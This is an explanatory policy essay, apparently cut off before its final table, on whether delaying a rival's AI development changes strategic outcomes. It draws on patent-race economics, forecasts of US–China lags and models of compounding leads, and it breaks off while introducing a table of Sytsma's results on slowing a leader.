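# Do small delays to a rival's AI development change strategic outcomes, and how could such delays be measured?

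## What does it mean to delay a rival, and what would count as a changed outcome?

To delay a rival in artificial intelligence is to make it reach some level of ability later than it otherwise would have. The rivals are usually the United States and China, where a handful of companies build the most capable systems. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. The US government titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Anthropic has argued that America's task is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

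The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given date. The leader is whoever has those systems, and the follower is whoever comes next. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Delays of a few months attract attention because they are about as long as the whole lead.

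Delaying a company is different from delaying a country, though. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Google held about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. On this view, the amount of compute in a single project is what matters, so a country with less compute overall could still catch up by pooling what it has. Companies in the same country also compete with each other, and slowing one American developer may not affect the American lead.

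There are four main ways to slow a rival. A government can withhold chips or the machines that make them, as the United States has done to China through export controls since 2022. A developer can guard its methods and its model weights (the parameters a model learns in training), and can try to block distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. A state can sabotage a rival's data centre or training run, or threaten to. Rivals can also agree on limits that slow all of them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported one such plan, which would put off superintelligence until 2040.

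An agreement among AI developers delays them only if it limits how fast they can develop AI. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord leaves each company free to develop as fast as before.

### Gap, lag, catch-up time and delay

People use "behind" for several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

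The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower on a given date. The follower's lag, which is also the leader's lead, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Kokotajlo had confused the two measures in an earlier essay, and withdrew a central step of its argument after noticing the mistake.

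Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It can be far longer than the lag. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways: by its own research, at a speed *a*, and by diffusion, the passing of know-how from the leader through papers, staff, copying or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G* each month. Once the leader halts and the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly on its own research. In the simplest version it needs

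ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* / *a*

and *u* compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its catch-up time is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the lag. With *u* at about 3.9 the ratio is two, so a six-month lag means twelve months of catching up.

The six- and twelve-month figures are judgments from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan infers from them that diffusion accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured that share. The result also depends on resources. In the fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, a follower six months behind with the same compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

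*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 four to five months behind the American frontier in July 2026, on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. It also projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly nine to eleven months after that model's release. That forecast is for matching a single model, which is not quite the same as catching up with the leader, because the leader keeps advancing and the follower can keep learning from it.

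Delay is a different kind of quantity from all of these. For any level of ability *c*,

delay(*c*) = date the rival reaches *c* with the act − date it would have reached *c* without it.

Analysts can observe only the first date. They have to estimate the second, because it depends on what would have happened without the act. Because neither date involves the leader, a change in the lag between leader and follower is poor evidence of a delay. For example, suppose the leader reaches level 1 in January of year 1 and the follower reaches it in September, a lag of eight months. Two things might happen next.

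| | Leader reaches level 2 | Follower would have reached it undisturbed | Follower reaches it | Lag at level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower is closing fast and the leader withholds chips | January, year 2 | March, year 2 | June, year 2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| The leader makes a discovery and nobody interferes with anyone | May, year 1 | March, year 2 | March, year 2 | 10 months | none |

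In the top row, the chip restriction delays the follower by three months, but a newspaper would probably report that it had failed because the lag shrinks from eight months to five. In the bottom row, the follower arrives exactly when it would have anyway, but the lag grows to ten months and someone will claim credit for the increase.

Claims about what has helped a follower have the same problem. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap between American and Chinese models without distillation. He may well be right, but release dates can't confirm it.

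### Three shapes of delay

A delay can differ from one level of ability to the next. Whether it lasts depends on what the act took away.

If an attack or an order halts a rival's research for three months and work then resumes, the rival's later milestones will in practice come less than three months late. Chips on order keep arriving and other developers keep publishing during the stop, so the rival restarts with better tools and makes up part of the time. If everything the rival depends on had stopped as well, every later milestone would come the full three months late. Gan's model of an agreed pause also lets a follower catch up faster after a stop. In the model, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is using it for research. A follower that would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause therefore needs only 5.74 months two years into it, although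 the capability gap has not changed.

The delay from a one-off loss of resources, such as a burnt-out data centre or a seized shipment, can last or fade depending on how the rival grows. Suppose a rival's compute doubles every six months, and it loses half of that compute overnight. If its growth depends on the compute it already has, say because revenue from running models pays for the next chips, it stays six months behind its old path indefinitely. If a government or investors keep buying the chips they had planned to buy, the lost compute becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. The delay then shrinks from six months at first to about two and a half months after half a year, and to little more than one month after a year.

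These delays are measured in months of compute, and the resulting delays in ability are usually shorter. In the calibration that Gan uses for rival labs, cutting the share of a lab's compute that goes to research from half to a quarter moves its arrival at the final milestone from 18 months to 22.1 months. Halving research compute adds only 4.1 months because the slower lab has more total compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

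A lower growth rate does the most lasting damage. If a rival's compute doubles every eight months instead of every six, it reaches the first doubling two months late and the third six months late. The delay grows for as long as the restriction holds. After that, the accumulated delay persists or fades in the same way as a one-off loss.

Real measures do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. If chip sales are banned, a rival with other suppliers loses a few shipments, while a rival with no other suppliers grows more slowly for years. A delay that disappears within a year can still matter more than a persistent one if something decisive happens during that year.

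### What a delay might change

Most obviously, a delay might change who reaches a milestone first, such as building AI that can do AI research without people. Delaying a follower changes this only if the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader. A follower can also take the lead for a while and still not reach the milestone first. In one run of Gan's model, a follower secretly breaks a 36-month pause and passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

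A larger prize is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority, in technology and otherwise, that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis). In debates about rival states, it means a lead large enough for its holder to prevent the others from ever catching up. The holder has this advantage even if it is too cautious or too decent to use it.

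This standard is hard to meet. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will in any of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI progress may be too continuous for any single step to confer such an advantage, that robotics may be too slow to turn it into weapons, and that a lead big enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent may be impossible to achieve.

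A leader may also make a smaller gain in bargaining power, getting better terms in a negotiation or better odds in a war but still having to compromise. Mateusz treats this as a separate result of a race, and it seems the more realistic one to look for when a delay lasts a few months.

Delaying a rival could also give the leader more time for safety work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that every month of lead will matter for safety, since the greatest risks come in a tight race. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months testing a system before anyone passes it, and possibly longer if the follower needs more than six months to catch up. But the rival's delay doesn't improve safety unless the leader slows down.

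The last outcome is the balance of deployed economic and military power, which depends on how widely AI is used as well as on who has the best model. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may already be years ahead in adoption, with AI at work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. If so, a few months' delay at the frontier could matter little, because adoption takes much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar argument from history, noting that electricity made Edison rich but did not change the overall balance of power, and that every developed country now has it.

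That essay assumes AI is a normal transformative technology, and much of the disagreement about delay is about this assumption. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, also on Astral Codex Ten, considers a world in which true superintelligence is possible. In that world, a three-month American lead might be enough to make China think about striking US data centres.

The same delay can matter for one outcome and not another. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a restriction delays the follower by three more. The order of arrival does not change. The leader has three extra months it could use for safety work, and perhaps a slightly stronger bargaining position. The delay gives it a decisive advantage only if the lead needed for one is between six and nine months, and nobody knows whether it is. The number of factories running AI probably stays about the same.

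### The value of one more month

A lead over a rival can be very valuable even when extending it adds almost nothing, a distinction that arguments about delay often miss. Let *W*(*L*) be the value of a lead of *L* months for any one of these outcomes. A delay that adds a month to the lead is worth *W*(*L* + 1) − *W*(*L*). For example, if a leader needs eight months to test a system properly and partial testing is useless, all of the value comes from extending the lead from seven months to eight, and a ninth month adds nothing.

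People who disagree about how much the AI race matters can still agree about the marginal value of a lead, meaning the benefit of extending it slightly. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that AI competition has a finish line but accept that American superiority can be beneficial on the margin. They object that officials treat a marginal benefit as a reason to stop weighing costs. Someone who thinks the race is all-important could also conclude that a particular month of delay is not worth much, because the leader is already safely ahead.

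Gan defines the "value of a month" as the fall in cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly catastrophe risk, when a lab slows down enough to arrive one month later. For labs racing at full speed, the value is 0.083 in a model that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. If all the danger came from having a system of fixed riskiness in use, and none from building stronger ones, the value would be negative because an extra month would add risk. The figure applies to a lab that slows its own progress, so a month taken from a rival has this value only if the leader uses it to go slower.

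## When does a small head start decide a race?

Economists have studied who wins races and why since around 1980. They usually consider companies racing for a patent, because the first to finish gets a much larger reward than one that finishes a day later. The effect of a small head start depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In some models a one-day lead decides the race at the outset, while in others past work gives no advantage, so nobody can be ahead.

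### Why a follower might quit at once

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms working towards the same patent, one of which starts slightly earlier. Each firm pays a fixed cost for every month it stays in the race, and it can't return once it stops. Its chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with the total time it has spent on the project. The prize is big enough for a firm working alone to expect a profit, but too small for both to expect one if they both keep going until somebody wins.

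Under these conditions the later firm drops out immediately, however short the head start. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount. The reasoning works backwards from later in the race:

1. As a firm gains experience, its monthly chance of success rises. Eventually it has enough experience that carrying on is worthwhile even if its rival never quits.
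2. The leader gets to that point first, because both firms gain experience at the same rate and the follower has no way to speed up.
3. From then on the leader will not leave. The follower has less experience and would lose money by staying, so it has to quit.
4. Both firms can see this coming. The early months of research cost more than they return, and the follower would be paying for them only to be forced out later. It does better to quit at the start.

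The follower might have won if it had stayed, since discovery is partly luck, but its chance of winning isn't worth the cost. The argument also assumes that neither firm can commit itself in advance. If the follower could commit to staying in no matter what, the leader might leave instead.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that where competition does change its behaviour, it does so only in the first stage. Once its rival has given up, a leader can go at whatever pace suits it. They also found that the winner depends on each side's distance to the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A rival that starts further back could therefore still be the favourite if it values the prize more.

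If AI worked like this, most delays would be pointless. A rival that is already behind has no reason to compete, so delaying it another three months would change nothing. A delay would matter only if it moved a rival from just ahead to just behind, and it would then decide the race.

### When the follower stays in

The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show that overtaking can happen in a race with several stages. They call it "leapfrogging", which means passing the leader in accumulated progress rather than winning from behind through a lucky discovery.

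If the firms have to make a preliminary discovery before they can start on the patentable design, a follower with less experience might make it first. Its chance of final success then jumps above the leader's, possibly by enough to make the leader quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may drop out at the start, compete for a limited time or stay in throughout the first stage. Early breakthroughs can also be worth more than late ones, because a breakthrough drives the other firm out only until a certain date, when that firm has enough experience to carry on anyway. A delay during the early period could therefore hurt a follower more than an equally long one later.

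Hidden progress has a similar effect. In another of the 1983 models, research involves no luck, but each firm sees its rival's moves only after a lag. In each period a firm can take one step towards the finish, or two steps at more than double the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides ties. Solving the model with these invented numbers gives the following.

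| Leader's lead | Leader's behaviour | Follower's behaviour | Follower's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 50% | 2 |
| One step | Takes two steps 40% of the time, otherwise one | Takes two steps 40% of the time, otherwise quits | 12% | 7 |
| Two steps or more | Takes one step | Quits | 0% | 9 |

When one firm leads by a single step, both firms need to keep their next move unpredictable. If the leader always took the cheaper single step, the follower could draw level before the leader noticed. The follower would quit if the leader always took two steps, and the leader would then be spending money on speed it didn't need.

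The first step of lead is worth 5 to the leader, which is half the prize. The second is worth 2, and a third would be worth nothing. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that halving the information lag halves the gap at which a follower will still compete. As the lag shrinks towards zero, the follower once again quits whenever it is behind. A three-month lead might therefore be decisive between rivals that watch each other closely, but easy to overturn if they can hide six months of work. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) extends the analysis of secrecy to competitors whose private information changes at random during the race.

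A follower can also stay in the race because neither side knows how quickly its research will pay off. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models rivals that react to each other under this uncertainty. The leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. Delaying the follower in this model would therefore reduce effort as well as widen the gap, while delaying the leader would narrow the gap and intensify the race. The leader's extra effort also suggests that a lead might be self-reinforcing, though that depends on more than effort.

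At the other extreme, a head start gives no lasting advantage. Doraszelski (2003) calls such races memoryless and traces them to models by Loury, by Lee and Wilde, and by Reinganum between 1979 and 1982. In these models the waiting time for a discovery follows an exponential distribution, so past spending has no effect on current prospects. A project that has run for three years has the same chance of succeeding next month as one that began yesterday. Fudenberg and colleagues objected that this is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

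AI development is not memoryless, because developers build on the chips, code and experience they already have. But a project that depends on one unpredictable insight could be nearly memoryless, and the memoryless case shows how little a delay achieves when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

### How much does a delay add to the chance of winning?

Two rough calculations give a sense of the size. Their inputs are illustrative, and neither comes from a published study.

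Start with two equal memoryless projects, each with an average wait of 36 months. If both keep working, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. Now suppose something idles one of them for three months. The other has a probability of 1 − e^(−3/36), or about 8 percent, of succeeding during the stoppage. If it doesn't, the idle project restarts and the two are exactly level again. The working project's chance of winning is therefore

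(1 − e^(−3/36)) + 0.5e^(−3/36) = 1 − 0.5e^(−3/36) ≈ 54 percent.

If a rival stops work completely for three months, the other side's chance of winning rises by four percentage points. The effect is the same in the first year as in the third, provided nobody has won yet. It depends on the length of the stoppage relative to the average wait. If the average wait were 12 months instead of 36, the same stoppage would raise the chance to about 61 percent.

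The other calculation allows for a real lead. Suppose the leader expects to reach some milestone seven months before the follower, in line with the average Chinese lag. Neither side knows exactly when it will arrive. Assume that the difference between their arrival dates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 12 months. If *L* is the expected lead and *σ* is the standard deviation, the leader arrives first with probability

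Φ(*L* / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *L* at 7 and *σ* at 12 this is about 72 percent. If a restriction delays the follower's arrival by a further three months, *L* becomes 10 and the probability rises to about 80 percent. The 12-month figure is a guess, and the calculation also requires the full three months of delay to survive until the milestone.

One more month of lead raises the leader's chance of arriving first by approximately φ(*L* / *σ*) / *σ*, where φ is the height of the bell curve. For any given *σ*, this gain is largest in a level race, when *L* is zero. It then equals about 0.4 / *σ*, so it grows as the arrival dates become more predictable. The table shows how many percentage points a three-month delay adds to the leader's chance.

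| Standard deviation of the difference in arrival dates | Level race | Leader 7 months ahead | Leader 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 36 months | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A small delay can make little difference even when arrival dates are predictable. With a standard deviation of three months, a leader seven months ahead wins 99 percent of the time, so delaying the follower is almost useless. For a given lead, a one-month delay adds most to the leader's chance of winning when the standard deviation is about as long as the lead. When arrival dates are very uncertain, a three-month delay adds about three percentage points to the chance of winning, whether the race is level or the leader is two years ahead.

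So someone who claims that a few months of delay will decide the AI race must believe that the rivals would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time, and that the gap between their arrival dates is predictable to within a few months. Forecasts of AI milestones usually differ by years, but some of that uncertainty affects both sides equally and drops out of the gap. If nobody knows whether a milestone is three years away or ten, but the follower reliably gets there half a year after the leader, *σ* is still small.

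Both calculations also hold the rivals' effort fixed. The delay would matter more if the follower became discouraged and reduced its effort, and less if it responded by spending more.

### Does AI competition have a finish line?

A patent race ends when someone gets the patent. It is much less obvious what ends an AI race, and Arbel and Tokson say that nothing does.

In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. They assume that the race ends when one state builds it. The state with greater capability is more likely to win, and the same lead gives it a better chance as uncertainty falls. When there is almost no uncertainty, the smallest lead guarantees a win. They describe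 the uncertainty partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. They also acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own system, which the model doesn't include.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, do without a finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously for as long as no disaster occurs. A firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profit at the rate

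e^(*αA* − *βB*),

where *α* measures how much its own progress helps it and *β* how much its rival's progress hurts it. Developing at full speed adds one unit of capability per unit of time, so it is natural to count capability in months of full-speed work.

Under the formula, setting the rival back by *G* months multiplies the leader's profit by e^(*βG*) for as long as the setback lasts. If *β* were 0.02 a month, a three-month delay would raise the leader's profit by about 6 percent, whether the leader was one month ahead or twenty. Without a finish line, there is no moment at which a small lead wins everything, and the value of a month's delay no longer depends on how close the race is.

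AI competition probably has elements of both. Ordinary sales of AI services resemble the continuous model, since customers can switch to a better product next year. A decisive strategic advantage would be a true finish line. People disagree about small leads largely because they disagree about whether such an advantage is possible and whether anyone is close to it.

### How big is the winner's advantage?

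Even in a race with a finish line, the runner-up may still gain something. Roussel and colleagues represent this with a number *W* between 0 and 1. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A low *W* means that the loser shares in the benefits, or that the winner can't quickly turn its technology into military power.

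If we ignore catastrophe, the value of a delay is the change in the chance of winning multiplied by *W*. In the seven-month example, the extra three months raise that chance by nearly eight percentage points. That is worth almost 8 percent of a win if *W* is 1, but about 2 percent if *W* is 0.25. Nobody has measured *W*, and people who argue about the AI race often disagree about it without saying so.

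In the model, *W* also affects whether states prefer to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its system, which harms both sides. A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if that harm is large enough compared with the value of a safe win. Applying the model's formula to two evenly matched states with little uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale) shows that the harm must be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win when *W* is 1, but only 0.8 times when *W* is 0.7.

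In the model, a head start lowers the leader's threshold for pausing and raises the follower's. If *W* is 1 and the leader gains an advantage of 0.1 on the model's scale, the leader's threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.4, because it has less need to race in order to win, and the follower's rises to about 2.8. Delaying a follower could therefore make the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The model's units of capability don't correspond to months, so it can't show how long the delay would have to be.

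### Would the rival give up?

In the patent models, a tiny lead can end the contest, but only if the follower quits. It quits because research is expensive and the market can't support two firms. Neither condition fits the competition between the United States and China very well. A developer with the second-best model can still sell it, and a government may want its own AI industry whether or not it makes a profit. Alibaba, for example, does not appear to have given up. Roussel and colleagues cite the announcement by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars.

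Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so falling behind never makes it too expensive for a firm to continue. They study one pattern of behaviour in which both firms always race and another in which the leader may slow down for safety. In both, a firm that is behind develops at full speed.

Individual companies are more likely to behave like the firms in the patent models, because they must pay for each new AI model out of revenue or investment. A delay might lead a struggling developer's investors to stop funding it, though its staff and chips could then go to a competitor in the same country.

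When the follower stays in the race, the leader also loses one of the benefits of leading. In the patent models, the leader slows down because no one is still competing with it. An AI leader that has delayed its rival by three months still has competition, so it has to decide whether slowing down is worth losing some of its lead.

### Can rivals see each other's progress?

AI developers can see each other's public models but know much less about the systems their competitors are still testing internally. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when rivals see each firm's internal progress only after a fixed lag, at deployment.

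The two firms would be safe if they both kept to an agreed pace *g*, a fraction of full speed. A safety threshold advances at the same fixed pace, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable deployed system has moved beyond it. A firm can secretly switch to full speed while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. If the rival takes *L* months to find out, the cheating firm gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) months of full-speed progress. With a six-month lag and an agreed pace of half speed, the lead is three months. The rival can then race too, but the lead is permanent because both firms have the same top speed.

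The risk determines whether this temptation destroys the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising risk of a race into a single constant rate and compare it with the growth in profits that the firms would give up by pacing themselves. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth from both firms racing, no lag is short enough to sustain the agreement. If the rate is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing, the agreement can survive any lag. Between these two values, provided the risk never climbs too high, the agreement survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would let competitors learn about internal progress before deployment.

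Slow detection also makes it harder for firms to stop racing altogether. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse firms that can each stop for good but learn only after a random delay that the other has stopped. Each would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has. If detection is very slow, both may race until disaster strikes. If it is fast enough, both stop, but they may overshoot the limit that would apply if each could immediately see the other stop. The expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

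Greater visibility therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because neither side can build a lead in secret. But in a race for a single prize, it also makes a small lead more decisive, because the follower can no longer catch up unnoticed. At present, both sides have to guess how large the lead is. A leader that seems to be seven months ahead on public models may be only three months ahead if its rival holds back finished systems for longer than the leader does.

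## Do small leads grow or fade?

As with Kokotajlo's two cars, a lead that stays the same length in months can be worth more and more in ability. If both sides follow the same path, the follower today is where the leader was *L* months ago. The leader's advantage is then

capability now / capability *L* months ago,

which is simply how much the leader has grown during the lag. If capability doubles every *d* months, the advantage is 2^(*L*/*d*).

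| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 512 times |

Delaying a follower by three months increases the leader's advantage much more when progress is fast than when it is slow. But if capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same from year to year.

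The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows if progress accelerates. Suppose capability doubles every time the period remaining before some date halves. If the follower stays three months behind, the ratio is 1 + 3/*s* when the leader has *s* months left. It is 1.25 a year before the date, 2 three months before, 4 one month before and about 14 one week before. Capability can't grow without limit, so progress would have to slow down before the date, and the later it slows, the larger the ratio becomes.

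In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese score seven months earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates a relationship between ECI scores and training compute that implies about 4.5 points per doubling of compute. On that basis, the American lead was equivalent to having 3.8 times as much effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The figure is rough because the error ranges of the two scores overlap.

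Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. At the older pace, a seven-month lead would have been worth only about twice as much effective compute.

If AI speeds up AI research in both countries, the follower goes through the same acceleration a few months later, so acceleration alone does not lengthen the lead in months. The lead grows only if the leader's success deprives the follower of something it needs, such as customers or chips, or if the follower had less of it to begin with. The lead shrinks when the follower copies the leader's work.

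### A model of compounding leads

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead becomes permanent. Sytsma models two blocs of countries after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human workers at any task. The leading bloc has a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy widens its lead and the other bloc can no longer restore the balance.

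The model tracks gaps in technology (*x*, how good each bloc's AI is), deployment (*z*, how widely it uses AI), hardware (*h*, its capacity to run AI) and income (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. Once any initial advantage has faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

- technology: *λ₁x* + *βz*
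- deployment: *λ₂z* + *ρx*
- hardware: *λ₃h* + *μy*

If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, a penalty reduces it, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

| Term | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λ₁* | Effect of a technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ₂* | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ₃* | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
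| *β* | Better technology learned from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | Wider deployment gained from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | Hardware growth paid for by higher income | 0.003 to 0.10 |

Negative values of *λ* bring the blocs together through copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment. The terms *β*, *ρ* and *μ* push them apart. Only *λ₁* can do either, and it pushes them apart if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, which makes *λ₁* positive. Sytsma models an intelligence explosion this way.

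A lead can also grow without one. If *λ₁* is negative and hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

*βρ* > *λ₁λ₂*.

The left side is the strength of a feedback loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology widens its use. The right side is the product of the two decay rates. Suppose a technology gap would halve in five years on its own (*λ₁* = −0.14) and a deployment gap in three and a half (*λ₂* = −0.20). The right side is then 0.028. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the lead grows, but the logarithmic gap takes about 21 years to double, which may be too slow to matter.

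When hardware is scarce, growth depends on reinvestment instead. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. The lead then grows if

*βμ* > *λ₁*(*λ₃* + *μ*).

With *λ₁* and *β* as in the growing example and *λ₃* also at −0.20, *μ* has to exceed about 0.08 for a lead to grow. Sytsma equates the top of the range for *μ*, 0.10, with investing 10 percent of GDP a year in AI infrastructure, so 0.08 would be about 8 percent. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was roughly 0.4 percent of GDP in late 2025. A lead would therefore need something like a wartime mobilisation to grow, unless learning from deployment is much stronger than in the example.

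### What a longer head start changes

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years with randomly drawn values. The leader begins with an outside boost to its technology, deployment and hardware that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The size of the boost also varies, so a 3-month boost is not equivalent to a 3-month lag. Investment responds quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs ("fast capital") and slowly in the rest.

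| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start produces more extreme gaps but barely changes the share of runs in which the gap closes. Sytsma concludes that the length of the head start affects how severe the outcome is, but not its type.

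This follows from how the model is built. Whether a lead grows depends only on the feedback terms, so a head start of any length cannot turn a fading lead into a growing one. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow forever would settle at some very large size. The model also has no threshold, such as the invention of a decisive weapon, at which a few months could change the type of outcome.

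In this model, early differences can have large effects on timing. If the logarithmic gap grows at 30 percent a year, doubling its starting size brings the 100-fold gap forward by ln(2)/0.3, or about 2.3 years. But doubling the starting gap could take much more than a small delay. Extending the head start from three to six months raises the share of 100-fold outcomes by six or seven percentage points, with a sampling error of about three points because each row uses only 500 runs for each type of capital.

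### How far to trust the headline numbers

About half of all runs end with the leader 100 times richer than the follower. That share is weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because it depends heavily on the range chosen for *λ₁*.

Sytsma draws *λ₁* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 percent, of draws, and in all of those the lead grows whatever the other values are. Applying the hardware condition to the remaining draws suggests that the lead fades in a little over half of them, or about 20 percent of all draws, which is almost exactly what the simulations found. If the range stopped at 0.10 instead of 0.50, the share of fading leads would be about 40 percent. The finding that 96 percent of 100-fold gaps involve self-reinforcing technology has the same weakness, because it also depends on the chosen range.

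Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling effective compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes this growth four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Sytsma also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down.

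Using this number for 20 years is a problem because it describes how fast a leader with automated research pulls away from a follower without it. If the follower automates its own research six months later, that advantage lasts six months. The feedback could still be positive after that, because progress may keep accelerating on both sides, but the calculation doesn't show that it would be near 0.50.

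The model also assumes that the same bloc starts ahead in everything. The United States leads in frontier models, but China may be ahead in adoption. If the technological leader trails in deployment, *z* is negative and learning from deployment narrows the technology gap. With *β* at 0.5 and the follower using AI 1.65 times as widely, this learning alone would narrow the gap by 0.25 a year. In a companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that China's capacity to deploy AI and build infrastructure could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

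### What happens when the follower slows the leader

Sytsma also tested whether a 100-fold gap could be prevented. In these simulations, the follower starts acting against the leader when the leader's income is five times its own, so the results are a better guide to what China could do to a dominant United States than to what American chip controls do to China.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the leader's foreign markets. The table shows how often each policy prevents a 100-fold gap by year 20.

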